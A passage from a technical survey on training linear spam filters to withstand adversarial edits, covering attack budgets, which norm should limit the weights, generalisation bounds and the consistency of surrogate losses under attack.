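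Because the limit ignores the vector's length, a spammer with a logistic loss may have no best response: if any permitted direction has a negative score, he can keep lowering his loss by lengthening the vector. Scaling every embedding to length 1 would solve this, but it would also turn the limit back into a norm ball. The squared ℓ2 distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so a similarity of at least 0.9 means a distance of at most 0.45, and 0.999 means at most 0.045. (The paper also says that the permitted set is not convex, but its proof works only for negative thresholds, and all those it tests are positive.)

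The experiments followed the design of the 2024 paper and used the same email and Amazon review collections, but replaced word features with embeddings of 512 numbers. The adversary could alter 1, 2, 5 or 10 of the training texts, with a threshold of 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999. The best of these filters had a higher P4 score than ordinary logistic regression in every test year on both collections. It also generally beat Brückner and Scheffer's model, which had to use an ℓ2 penalty.

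But "best" here means the best of twelve settings, chosen separately for each year. The results from 100 random starting points are more informative. With two alterable texts, the median filter was consistently worst at a threshold of 0.9, which suggests that this limit was too loose. Allowing ten alterable texts instead of fewer helped in 2001 and 2006 and hurt in 2002 and 2003. The effects were small. The Euclidean distance between the median filter's yearly P4 scores and those of ordinary logistic regression never exceeded 0.022, so the two scores cannot have differed by more than that in any year.

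Benfield and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from pairs of original and altered messages, but note that a filter's operator is unlikely to have earlier versions of spam. A threshold from another system can't be used instead, because similarities depend on the embedding. *SPARTA* (2025), which tests image-segmentation models with paraphrased instructions, looked for the cosine threshold that best separates paraphrases from other texts. The best values for its embedding were 0.8 and 0.825, far below the 0.99 or more that worked better on the emails. Even at 0.825, about a third of the pairs that met the threshold were not paraphrases.

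### When the edited message is no longer spam

Limits on how much an edit can change a message's meaning are meant to exclude edits that make the message no longer spam. A norm ball can contain many such edits. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, assume that the true labels also come from a linear score, w⋆·x. They call an attack consistent if the edit δ changes the classifier's answer but not the true score, so that w⋆·δ = 0.

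The earlier filter has a weight of 2 for "free" and −1 for "meeting", so the spam message that uses "free" 1.5 times and "meeting" 0.5 times per hundred words has a margin of 2.5. We assume that a message is truly spam if it uses "free" more than once per hundred words, whatever else it contains, and that the spammer has an ℓ∞ budget of 1.

- If any edit counts, he lowers "free" to 0.5 and raises "meeting" to 1.5. The margin falls to −0.5, and the message passes.
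- If the message must remain spam, he can lower "free" only to just above 1, and the margin stays above 0.5.
- If the attack must be consistent, he can change only "meeting", and the margin falls to 1.5.

The first message is no longer spam, so the filter is right to let it through. The usual robust error still counts this as a mistake because it compares the filter's output with the original label, so it is too high as a measure of what spammers can achieve. The error under consistent attacks is too low because it excludes edits that change the true score without changing the label. The error a spammer can cause with messages that are still spam lies between the two.

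For a linear filter, the reach of a consistent attack is ε times the smallest value of ‖w − μw⋆‖* over all real μ. In the example, this is the smallest value of |2 − μ| + |−1|, which is 1, while ‖w‖* is 3. Allowing only consistent attacks therefore has the same effect here as cutting the budget to a third. As the filter learns the true rule, w approaches a multiple of w⋆, so the reach of consistent attacks shrinks to zero, but the ordinary reach ε‖w‖* does not.

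A filter can remain vulnerable even when inconsistent attacks are excluded. Vilucchio and colleagues show that, if the attack budget stays fixed as the number of features grows, a consistent attack eventually exists for almost every input. Their result assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that the errors in the weights are spread over all the features. Inconsistent attacks are hard to identify in spam because nobody knows w⋆, and whether a message is spam depends on what it says, not on a weighted sum of its words. A designer can still apply the idea by forbidding edits that would defeat the spammer's purpose, such as removing the link he wants people to click.

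### What the wrong budget costs

In *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012) trained filters against one strength of attack and tested them against others. They used the hinge loss and let the adversary alter only spam. In their free-range model, the adversary can move each feature up to a fraction C of the way to the lowest or highest value it normally takes. In their restrained model, the adversary can move each feature only towards its average value in legitimate mail, and by a smaller share of the gap when the two values are far apart. At full strength, for example, if a feature has the value 3 in a spam message and averages 1 in legitimate mail, the adversary can close half the gap and lower it to 2.

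The test attack, which matched neither model, moved every feature of a spam example some fraction of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate example. The table shows percentage accuracy at different attack strengths on a collection of 350,000 web pages with 254 features.

| Attack assumed in training | No attack | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SVM) | 87.4 | 76.9 | 64.4 | 53.4 | 42.7 |
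| Free-range, C = 0.1 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 72.7 | 59.1 | 46.3 |
| Free-range, C = 0.3 | 76.0 | 74.6 | 73.2 | 64.3 | 43.6 |
| Free-range, C = 0.7 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Restrained, strength 0.5 | 85.5 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 64.1 | 45.4 |
| Restrained, strength 0.9 | 82.2 | 80.3 | 74.9 | 67.1 | 47.8 |

The ordinary SVM, which assumes no attack, is the best choice only when there is none. At an attack strength of 0.7, its accuracy is 34 percentage points lower than without an attack. Assuming too large a budget also reduces accuracy. With C = 0.7, accuracy is 60.6% regardless of the attack, which suggests that the filter labels every page as spam. Similarly, in the worst-case formulas, all the weights vanish once the budget exceeds a threshold, so only the constant term determines the label.

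The shape of the perturbation set matters as much as its size. The restrained model at strength 0.5 and the free-range model at C = 0.3 have almost the same accuracy against an attack of strength 0.7. Without an attack, the restrained model is 9.5 points more accurate, because its perturbation set excludes edits that move spam away from legitimate pages. Zhou and colleagues write that the restrained model loses no accuracy when there is no attack, but the model at strength 0.9 is about 5 points less accurate than the ordinary SVM in that case.

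The accuracy lost by overestimating the spammer also depends on the data. On 4,601 emails with 57 features, where spam and legitimate mail are easier to separate, a free-range budget of 0.5 lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points without an attack and raised it by 12.4 points at an attack strength of 0.7. On the web pages, a budget of 0.3 lowered accuracy by 11.4 points without an attack and raised it by 10.9 points at the same attack strength.

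At full strength, the test attack gives each spam example the same features as a legitimate one. No filter can then tell them apart, and none of the methods reached 60% on the emails. A real spammer would have little use for such a message, because it is a copy of someone's legitimate mail as far as these features show. Results near full strength should therefore have little influence on the choice of budget.

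Zhou and colleagues recommend starting from an attack strength that experts consider plausible and increasing it until accuracy begins to fall. They suggest roughly 0.3 at most for the free-range model and roughly 0.5 at least for the restrained one. They also allow a separate limit for each feature, so a designer can let the spammer add any number of innocent words but not change the parts of the message that make it worth sending.

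## Which norm should limit the weights?

An attack with budget ε can lower every margin by ε‖w‖*, so the natural norm for limiting the weights is the dual of the norm that limits the edits. The shortest edit that brings a message with margin m to the decision boundary has length m/‖w‖*, so robustness depends on this ratio, not just on small weights. If the learner halves every weight, the attack can lower each margin by only half as much, but the margins also halve, and the filter classifies every message as before. With a limit on ‖w‖*, the learner has to find weights that give large margins relative to their dual norm.

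Two filters use the same vocabulary of 100 words. The sparse filter gives one word a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 0, while the even filter gives every word a weight of 1. Both have an ℓ2 norm of 10, so an ℓ2 penalty is the same for both. The table shows how much each of three attacks can lower a filter's margin.

| Attack | Norm of w that sets the reach | Sparse filter | Even filter |
|---|---|---|---|
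| ℓ∞ norm 0.1 | ℓ1 | 1 | 10 |
| ℓ2 norm 0.4 | ℓ2 | 4 | 4 |
| ℓ1 norm 2 | ℓ∞ | 20 | 2 |

If both filters give a message a margin of 5, the sparse one withstands only the ℓ∞ attack, and the even one withstands only the ℓ1 attack.

An ℓ1 limit pushes the learner towards a filter that uses few words, while an ℓ∞ limit pushes it towards even weights. This is easiest to see when the limit is so tight that all margins stay near zero, where every surrogate is almost a straight line. Without an attack, the learner then maximises w·g, where g is again the average of yx over the training messages. Suppose g = (0.3, 0.2, −0.1). Under an ℓ1 limit, the learner puts all the weight on the first word. Under an ℓ2 limit, its weights are proportional to g, as in (3, 2, −1). Under an ℓ∞ limit, all weights have the same size, as in (1, 1, −1). Looser limits give less extreme filters, but the same tendencies remain.

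### When a penalty is equivalent to an attack

An ordinary SVM, with its hinge loss and its penalty on the weights, has no adversary in its training problem. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that it is nevertheless the best defence against a certain adversary. He has a single budget c for the whole training set and may edit any messages he likes, as long as the lengths of all his edits add up to at most c. If no linear filter classifies every training message correctly, then for any weights

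largest total hinge loss = total hinge loss without edits + c‖w‖*

Each unit of editing raises the hinge loss by at most ‖w‖*, so the total cannot rise by more than c‖w‖*. The adversary can reach this bound by using his whole budget on one misclassified message. Its hinge loss is already positive, so every further drop in its margin raises the loss by the same amount.

For example, suppose ‖w‖* = 1, c = 1, and three messages have margins of 2, 0.5 and −0.5. Their hinge losses are 0, 0.5 and 1.5, for a total of 2. If the adversary uses all of c on the third message, its margin falls to −1.5 and the total rises to 3, which matches the formula. Using it all on the first message would leave the total at 2.

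The equivalence fails when a filter classifies everything correctly. With margins of 2, 3 and 4, a budget of 1 cannot cause any hinge loss, but the penalty is still 1, so the penalised loss is only an upper bound. It is also only an upper bound for the logistic loss, whose slope never reaches −1. Lowering a margin from −0.5 to −1.5 raises the logistic loss by 0.73, while the penalty adds 1.

More importantly for spam, the equivalence fails when each message has its own budget. If the adversary can make an edit of length 1 to each of the three messages in the first example, the margins fall to 1, −0.5 and −1.5, and the total hinge loss is 4. No single penalty strength reproduces this loss for all weights, because the reach is inside each message's loss and affects only messages whose altered margin is below 1. Xu and colleagues note that giving each of m messages the full shared budget would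 allow m times as much editing in total, and they call the result overly conservative.

Their point holds when the disturbance is random noise, which rarely pushes every message in its worst direction at once. But many spammers can each edit their own mail, and each chooses the changes that suit him. An SVM trained on 400 messages with a shared budget of 25 word changes protects against an average change of one sixteenth of a word per message. An ordinary penalty on the weights therefore cannot replace a model of the attack, even when the penalty uses the right norm.

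The squared loss has a similar equivalence, provided that the learner minimises the length of the residual vector rather than its square. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015) gives two versions. If the adversary can change the whole table of features by a total ℓ2 length of γ, the worst case adds γ‖w‖₂ to the loss. If the adversary can change each feature's column of values by an ℓ2 length of ρ, the worst case adds ρ‖w‖₁. The second result explains why the lasso selects few features, which *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) describes as a consequence of robustness. Neither version requires misclassified messages, because the squared loss can increase even when the original fit is perfect. In both versions, each budget again covers the entire training set.

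### The cost of a mismatched norm

A filter can be robust on its training mail and fail on new mail. One way to bound the difference is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of filters can fit random noise. Each of the n training messages gets a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each draw of signs, we take the largest average of σᵢ(w·xᵢ) that any filter w in the class achieves. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this maximum over all possible draws. A class that can match random signs closely can also fit chance patterns in the training data.

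If a loss lies between 0 and 1, then with 95% probability the average worst-case loss on new mail is at most the average on the training mail, plus twice the complexity of the worst-case losses, plus about 4.1/√n. If the loss is also decreasing, with a slope of at most 1 in size, the bound still holds with the complexity of the altered margins in place of that of the losses. A capped hinge loss meets these conditions, as does the logistic loss when its range is bounded and rescaled, but the squared loss does not.

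The altered margin is yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖*. Its match with the coin tosses is therefore the match of the original margin minus ε‖w‖* times the average toss. The second part can only help the filter match the tosses when their average is negative, which happens about half the time, and the average toss is typically no larger than 1/√n in size. This gives

complexity under attack ≤ clean complexity + (ε/(2√n)) × largest ‖w‖* in the class

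If the learner limits ‖w‖* to W, the last factor is W. If it limits another norm to W, the factor may be much larger. For example, weights with an ℓ2 norm of at most W can have an ℓ1 norm of up to √d·W, where d is the number of features. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) proved that this dependence on d is unavoidable under ℓ∞ attacks unless the learner limits the ℓ1 norm. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extended the result to other norms. The table shows the extra factor for 10,000 features.

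| Attack | ℓ1 limit on weights | ℓ2 limit on weights | ℓ∞ limit on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| ℓ2 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| ℓ1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Awasthi and colleagues also prove that the complexity under attack is at least as large as the clean complexity and at least 1/√2 times the attack term, so the upper bound is close to the actual complexity. But the bound applies to the whole class, and the filter that training finds may do much better than the worst one the limit allows.

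An ℓ1 limit is not always safe, even though its factor in the table is always 1, because the same W allows different filters under different norms. The even filter from before needs an ℓ1 limit of 100 but an ℓ2 limit of only 10. If the best filter is even, an ℓ1 limit loose enough to include it loses the √d advantage shown in the table.

#### Why ℓ2 can still win against an ℓ∞ attack

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, account for this by setting W to the norm of the true weights, which they assume classify every message correctly under attack. Up to a common factor and the confidence term, their bounds on the robust error under an ℓ∞ attack are

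ℓ1 limit: ‖x‖∞‖w⋆‖₁√(2 log 2d) + ε‖w⋆‖₁

ℓ2 limit: ‖x‖₂‖w⋆‖₂ + ε√d‖w⋆‖₂

where w⋆ is the vector of true weights and the norms of x are the largest in the training set. The following table evaluates them for 10,000 features. A dense vector has 10,000 entries of 1, and a sparse one has 100 entries of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The overall scale is arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

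| True weights | Messages | ℓ1 limit | ℓ2 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Sparse | 445 + 100ε | 100 + 1,000ε |
| Sparse | Dense | 445 + 100ε | 1,000 + 1,000ε |
| Dense | Sparse | 44,500 + 10,000ε | 1,000 + 10,000ε |
| Dense | Dense | 44,500 + 10,000ε | 10,000 + 10,000ε |

In the first row, ℓ2 gives the smaller bound for weak attacks, and ℓ1 does for budgets above about 0.38. In the second row, ℓ1 is better at every budget. In the third row, ℓ2 is much better, because the attack term is the same under both limits and the clean term is far lower under ℓ2. The budget in this row cannot exceed 0.01, because a message with 100 words scores at most 100, and an attack with a larger budget could cancel that score even under the true weights.

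Email resembles the first or third row because each message contains only a small part of the vocabulary. Against a strong ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is better if a few words carry most of the evidence, while ℓ2 is better if the evidence is spread over thousands of words.

These are comparisons of upper bounds, and Tsilivis and colleagues' own simulations disagree with the last row, which covers dense weights and dense data. The bounds predicted that methods favouring a small ℓ1 norm and those favouring a small ℓ2 norm would perform similarly under attack. In the simulations, they did about equally well without an attack, but the ℓ1 methods did much better under attack, with a gap of over 20 percentage points in robust generalisation when there were few training data. The simulations agreed with the bounds for dense weights and very sparse data, where the ℓ1 method had no advantage even under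 attack.

### Exact results for Gaussian data

*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* replaces the bounds with exact errors for data whose features are independent and normally distributed and whose true label is the sign of a linear score. The learner minimises the worst-case logistic loss plus λ times the sum of |wⱼ|ʳ, so r = 1 is an ℓ1 penalty and r = 2 an ℓ2 penalty. The number of examples n and the number of features d both grow to infinity while their ratio, α = n/d, stays fixed.

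In this limit, the error depends on only three properties of the learned weights: how well they align with the true weights, their ℓ2 norm, and their dual norm. The paper gives a small system of equations for these three numbers, so one can compute the error without training a classifier. It splits the robust error into the ordinary error and the boundary error, which is the share of examples that the classifier gets right until the adversary moves them.

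The alignment with the true weights determines the ordinary error. The boundary error also depends on how far the attack can move a score compared with the typical size of a score. For an ℓ∞ attack, this ratio is

ε × ‖w‖₁/(√d‖w‖₂)

The fraction is 1 if all weights have the same size and 1/√d if only one is nonzero. For example, suppose a classifier with 1,000 features is wrong half the time and ε = 0.2. Its boundary error is 7.9% if all its weights have the same size and 0.8% if only ten are nonzero and those ten are equal.

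The budget in this formula is rescaled so that the attack neither disappears nor overwhelms the classifier as d grows. A budget of 0.2 corresponds to a change of 0.2/√d per feature, or about 0.006 with 1,000 features of standard deviation 1. This small change still matters because it affects every feature at once.

The paper compares ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties, each with its best λ, at ε = 0.2. Simulations with 1,000 features and ten random datasets accompany the theoretical curves. When data are scarce, ℓ1 gives the lowest robust error. Its advantage comes from the boundary error, which only the ℓ1 penalty brings toward zero as α approaches zero. The benefit is limited because the ordinary error then approaches 50%, so the ℓ1 classifier is close to guessing, although an attack hardly makes it worse. In a comparison across attack budgets and amounts of data, ℓ1 beats ℓ2 when the attack is strong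 and data are scarce.

With as many examples as features and an ℓ∞ attack, the best exponent moves smoothly from r = 2 to r = 1 as the budget increases, so a penalty between the two is best for intermediate budgets. The paper attributes ℓ2's advantage when there is no attack to the Gaussian data. Under an ℓ3/2 attack, whose dual is ℓ3, the best exponent approaches 3 instead. Fixing λ at a small value rather than tuning it does not change the pattern.

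The same paper lets some features be harder to change than others. In one simulation, the squared length of an edit counts changes to half the features 2.5 times as much as changes to the other half. The dual penalty multiplies the squared weights on the easier-to-change features by 2.5 relative to the rest. This penalty gave a lower robust error than an ordinary ℓ2 penalty, and the gap grew with the budget. For a spam filter, this suggests a heavier penalty on the weights of words that spammers can easily add or drop, and a lighter one on features they need, such as the link they want people to click.

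#### Attacks that leave the true score alone

For consistent attacks, which leave the true score unchanged, the reach is ε times the minimum of ‖w − μw⋆‖* over μ. Vilucchio and colleagues point out that ‖w‖* is an upper bound on this minimum, so a dual-norm penalty also helps limit consistent attacks. However, the bound can be loose.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and the attack is ℓ∞. A filter with weights (1, 0) has an ℓ1 norm of 1, and one with weights (1, 1) has an ℓ1 norm of 2, so the dual-norm rule favours the first. But a consistent attack can change the first filter's score by up to ε and cannot change the second's. When the true weights are spread evenly, a strong ℓ1 penalty can therefore make a filter more vulnerable to consistent attacks, which matter most. This is another reason to avoid the dual norm when it conflicts with what the designer knows about the true weights.

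### The norm that the training algorithm imposes

A learner that sets no limit on the weights still favours some norm. If a filter can classify all the altered training messages correctly, the weights grow without limit under the logistic loss, but their direction converges. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a family of algorithms called steepest descent converges to the direction of the weights with the smallest norm among those that keep every altered margin at 1 or more. Their proof assumes infinitely small steps and the exponential loss exp(−m), which behaves like the logistic loss at large margins. The norm is ℓ2 for gradient descent and ℓ1 for coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the steepest slope at each step.

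The same solution minimises the algorithm's norm plus a multiple of the dual norm ‖w‖*, subject only to clean margins of at least 1. The attack adds the second term, and the multiple grows with ε. As the attack gets stronger, the solution therefore depends more on the dual norm and less on the choice of algorithm. At the largest ε that any linear filter can withstand on the training data, all the algorithms find the same direction.

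The two messages from Feng and Paudice's example show this shift. Both have label +1, with features (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5). For nonnegative weights, an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε leaves the first message with a margin of (0.5 − ε)w₁ + (0.25 − ε)w₂, which is never larger than the second message's margin. When both coefficients are positive, weights proportional to them achieve a given margin with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

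| Budget | Gradient descent | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 0.1 | (8, 3) | (1, 0) |
| 0.25 or more, but below 0.5 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Even the way the learner writes down the weights can change the norm. Tsilivis and colleagues replace each weight wⱼ with aⱼ² − bⱼ² and run gradient descent on a and b. This describes exactly the same filters. But the cheapest way to get a positive weight is to set bⱼ = 0 and aⱼ² = wⱼ, so the squared ℓ2 norm of the new parameters equals the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Gradient descent's preference for a small ℓ2 norm then becomes a preference for a small ℓ1 norm. (The proof shows only that training approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for this minimum.)

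In simulations with dense data and only four nonzero true weights, coordinate descent and the rewritten model beat ordinary gradient descent without an attack, and by more under an ℓ∞ attack. On average, coordinate descent's advantage grew as the attack budget rose from zero to a quarter of the largest feasible value, then shrank as the solutions converged. A designer who uses ordinary gradient descent to train against an ℓ∞ attack may therefore be using a poor norm without having chosen it.

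These results concern losses that keep falling as margins grow, and so do not cover the squared loss.

### Even weights against spammers who change few words

Most of this theory concerns ℓ∞ attacks, for which the dual rule favors few nonzero weights. A spammer who changes a few words is closer to an ℓ1 attacker, for whom the rule favors even weights, though the exact Gaussian results do not cover ℓ1 attacks. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, use the equivalence of Xu and colleagues to make this case. If the weights are even, no single word has much influence, and the spammer has to change many words to get through. An ℓ∞ penalty produces such weights because it depends only on the size of the largest weight, so the learner can raise the others to that size without increasing the penalty.

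When features record only whether a word is present, a spammer who changes k words can lower the score by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights. This sum is a norm that equals the ℓ∞ norm when k = 1 and the ℓ1 norm when k is the vocabulary size, so the right penalty for a budget of several words lies between the two.

For the two filters with 100 words, the sum is 10 for the sparse filter at any k and k for the even filter. The even filter therefore has the smaller sum for budgets below ten words. Above ten words its sum is larger, but a sparse filter that relies on a single word has already failed, because changing that word is enough to defeat it.

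Even weights have a practical cost. A filter that uses every word needs more memory and computing time, and its decisions are harder to interpret. Demontis and colleagues therefore propose a penalty that mixes the two norms:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

where a larger ρ, between 0 and 1, gives up sparsity for security. They measure evenness by ‖w‖₁/(d‖w‖∞), which is 1 if all weights have the same size and 1/d if only one is nonzero.

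They tested this penalty on the TREC 2007 emails, along with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ penalties and a mixture of ℓ1 and squared ℓ2. All five classifiers were trained with the hinge loss, and their features were the presence or absence of 200 words. In each of five repetitions, they drew 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages at random and used half for training and half for testing. The simulated spammer knew the filter and added or removed the words that would lower the score most. They measured how well each filter detected spam at false alarm rates of up to 10%.

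The ℓ∞ penalty gave the most secure filter, whose performance fell most slowly as the spammer changed more words. The mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ∞ was reasonably secure with far fewer nonzero weights. The filters were trained on unaltered mail, so the differences come from the penalties and not from simulated attacks. Each filter's settings were chosen partly to favor evenly spread weights, so the results do not show what ordinary tuning for accuracy would have produced. Because the training and test messages came from the same period, the experiment did not measure how the filters would handle new kinds of spam.

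A second test used PDF files, with 114 features that counted keywords associated with actions such as opening another document. An attacker can easily add keywords, but removing them may break the file. The ℓ∞ penalty was again the most secure, but the mixed penalty was more secure than the ordinary SVM despite having less even weights. Demontis and colleagues explain that their evenness measure allows for changes in both directions, while this attacker could only add keywords. Only the negative weights matter against this attacker, since adding a keyword with a positive weight makes a file look more suspicious. A designer could therefore require evenness only among the weights the attacker can exploit.

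Another defense against ℓ∞ attacks, besides sparse weights, is to exploit sparsity in the data. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) make each input sparse before a linear classifier scores it, and they support this approach with a theoretical analysis and tests on handwritten digits. "Sparse" can therefore describe the weights, the data or the attack, and only sparse attacks call for evenly spread weights.

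### Setting the radius

The norm determines which filters the constraint favors, and the radius determines how strongly. With a small radius, all margins stay near zero and every message has about the same influence. With a larger radius, the learner can fit the easy messages well, and the hard ones have more influence on the remaining adjustments. Under the logistic loss, a larger radius can lower the loss without changing any classification, so a low training loss is not evidence that the radius is right.

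Xu and colleagues suggest three ways to set the strength c of the penalty from the size of the expected disturbance:

- Split the training set into two equal halves and treat one as a disturbed copy of the other. The direction of the differences suggests a norm, and their total size suggests c.
- If the disturbance can be simulated, choose the c that its total length stays below in, say, 95% of cases. The penalised hinge loss is then an upper bound on the disturbed loss in at least 95% of cases.
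- Given probabilities for different totals, use their average. If totals of 10 and 30 are equally likely, c is 20, because the penalty is proportional to c.

All three suit noise better than spammers, whose response to a new filter is hard to predict from old mail.

Another option is to choose the attack budget first and then tune the penalty for the lowest robust error, as *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* does. For a linear filter this takes little computation. The designer trains with several penalties and counts the held-out messages whose margin is at most ε‖w‖*. For word-presence features, the sum of the k largest exploitable weights replaces ε‖w‖*. Tuning for ordinary accuracy can select too weak a penalty or the wrong norm, because filters trained with different norms often perform similarly until an attack begins.

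If the learner sets no explicit limit, the length of training limits the weights instead. When gradient descent starts from zero, the weights grow as training continues, so stopping early has an effect similar to setting a smaller radius. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* notes that adversarial training is more sensitive than ordinary training to the stopping time, the learning rate and the penalty on the weights. The designer should therefore also choose the stopping time by robust error on held-out mail.

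## Does minimising either loss lead to the fewest errors under attack?

The learner minimises a surrogate loss rather than the number of errors. Even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, the filter with the lowest worst-case logistic or squared loss may therefore make more mistakes under attack than another filter.

### Calibration and consistency

The robust surrogate risk of a filter is its average worst-case loss. Its robust error rate is the share of messages that the adversary can get misclassified. A surrogate is adversarially consistent for a distribution of mail if, for every sequence of filters whose robust surrogate risk approaches the minimum, the robust error rate also approaches its minimum. A surrogate is adversarially consistent if this holds for every distribution. In both definitions, the learner may use any score function, not just a linear one.

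Calibration is the same requirement for one input at a time. A loss is calibrated if, at any input, driving its expected value to the minimum also drives the expected 0–1 loss to the minimum. Without an attack, the loss at an input depends only on the score at that input, so the learner can treat each input separately, which makes calibration and consistency equivalent. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss has both properties exactly when it has a negative slope at margin 0. The logistic loss has slope −0.5 there and the squared loss −2, so both are consistent without an attack. For a message that is spam with probability η, the best score is log(η/(1 − η)) under the logistic loss and 2η − 1 under the squared loss. When η is 0.7, these scores are 0.85 and 0.4, and both are positive, so both give the right label.

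(The example in the first section, where minimising a convex loss gave a filter that was wrong on 90% of the data, does not contradict this. That filter had a single weight, whereas consistency assumes that the learner can use any score function.)

### The trouble with even odds

When η is ½, both formulas give a score of 0. This is optimal for every convex loss φ, because a score of z has an expected loss of ½φ(z) + ½φ(−z), which by convexity is at least φ(0). A score of 0 is harmless without an attack, since either label is wrong half the time. Under attack, scores near zero are dangerous because if nearby inputs have tiny scores of opposite signs, the adversary can pick whichever sign is wrong.

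*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a counterexample of this kind. All messages lie in a ball of radius R, and at every point a message is equally likely to be spam or legitimate. The adversary's budget is 2R, so it can move any message to any point in the ball. A filter that gives every message the same label is wrong half the time, and no filter does better.

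Suppose the filter gives the centre of the ball a score of 1/n and every other point a score of −1/n. The adversary moves each legitimate message to the centre, where the filter blocks it, and each spam message away from the centre, where the filter lets it through, so the robust error rate is 1. The worst margin is −1/n for every message, so the robust risk is log(1 + exp(1/n)) under the logistic loss and (1 + 1/n)² under the squared loss. For n = 100, these risks are 0.698 and 1.020, and the minimums are 0.693 and 1. As n grows, both risks approach their minimums while the robust error rate stays at 1.

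A linear filter can fail in the same way as the contrived-looking score function with one exceptional point. Suppose one feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, both labels are equally likely at every value, and the adversary has a budget of 1. A filter with weight 0.01 and no threshold has robust risks of about 0.698 and 1.020 for the two losses, and the adversary can push practically every message across the boundary. Setting the weight to zero and labelling everything by the threshold alone would halve the error rate.

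### Which losses the theorems rule out

In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) study linear filters whose weights have ℓ2 length 1. With such weights, an ℓ2 attack of budget ε succeeds exactly when the original margin is at most ε. A suitable loss must therefore penalise margins between 0 and ε as well as outright errors. Bao and colleagues prove that no convex function of the original margin, including the squared loss, is calibrated for this task. When the two classes are almost equally likely, a convex loss favours scores close to 0, inside the band that the filter should avoid.

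They also found losses that are calibrated for these filters. One is the shifted sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(m − τ)), with τ above 0. It falls from 1 to 0 along an S-shaped curve and is not convex. In the original version of the paper, they concluded that such losses are also consistent, but they withdrew that claim after *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) disproved it.

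Calibration does not guarantee the fewest errors under attack, because it treats each input separately, whereas a linear filter has to use the same weights for all of them. Suppose that the only possible weights are +1 and −1, and the attack budget is 0.1. Spam makes up 60% of the mail and always has the feature value 0.2, while legitimate mail always has the value 1. Under attack, the weight +1 classifies all the spam correctly and all the legitimate mail incorrectly, so its robust error rate is 40%, compared with 60% for −1. But the average shifted sigmoid loss with τ = 0.5 is 0.67 for +1 and 0.55 for −1, so the learner picks −1. Its loss is lower because the legitimate messages, which it classifies correctly, lie much farther from the boundary than the spam.

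Awasthi and colleagues call a loss H-consistent if it is consistent when the learner chooses from a restricted class H, such as linear filters. They extend the negative results for convex losses to generalised linear models and neural networks with one hidden layer. Their results also cover convex losses evaluated at the worst permitted input.

Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) prove in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that, when the learner may use any score function, no continuous loss is calibrated under attack if a score of 0 minimises the expected loss when the two classes are equally likely. This rules out every convex loss and two popular non-convex ones, the unshifted sigmoid and the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 at margin −1 to 0 at margin 1. For both, the losses at z and −z add up to 1, so every score, including 0, gives the same expected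 loss when the classes are equally likely.

Meunier and colleagues also show that the answer depends heavily on how a score of exactly zero is counted. Some earlier papers count it as an error for both labels. Under that rule, minimising a convex loss would not always lead to the fewest errors, even without an attack. For example, if there is a single input and both labels are equally likely, a score of 0 minimises the loss. The rule gives that score an error rate of 1, although predicting either label would be right half the time. Meunier and colleagues therefore count a zero score as a prediction of one of the two labels.

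#### The exact condition

Frank and Niles-Weed settle the question for unrestricted score functions. A loss is adversarially consistent if and only if some score has a lower expected loss at even odds than a score of 0 has:

lowest value of ½φ(z) + ½φ(−z) over all z < φ(0)

The table gives the value of the left-hand expression at a few scores. The ρ-margin loss is 1 for margins below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin ρ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. The capped squared loss, from Bao and colleagues, is 1 for margins below 0, equals the squared loss for margins between 0 and 1, and is 0 for margins above 1.

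| Loss | Score 0 | Score ±1 | Score ±3 | Adversarially consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.693 | 0.813 | 1.549 | no |
| Squared | 1 | 2 | 10 | no |
| Sigmoid, unshifted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.731 | 0.690 | 0.551 | yes |
| ρ-margin, ρ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Capped squared | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

If a loss meets the condition, the scores that minimise the expected loss are at least some fixed distance from 0, whatever the probability of each class. For the ρ-margin loss, this distance is ρ. Score functions that stay close to 0, like those in the counterexample, therefore have a risk well above the minimum.

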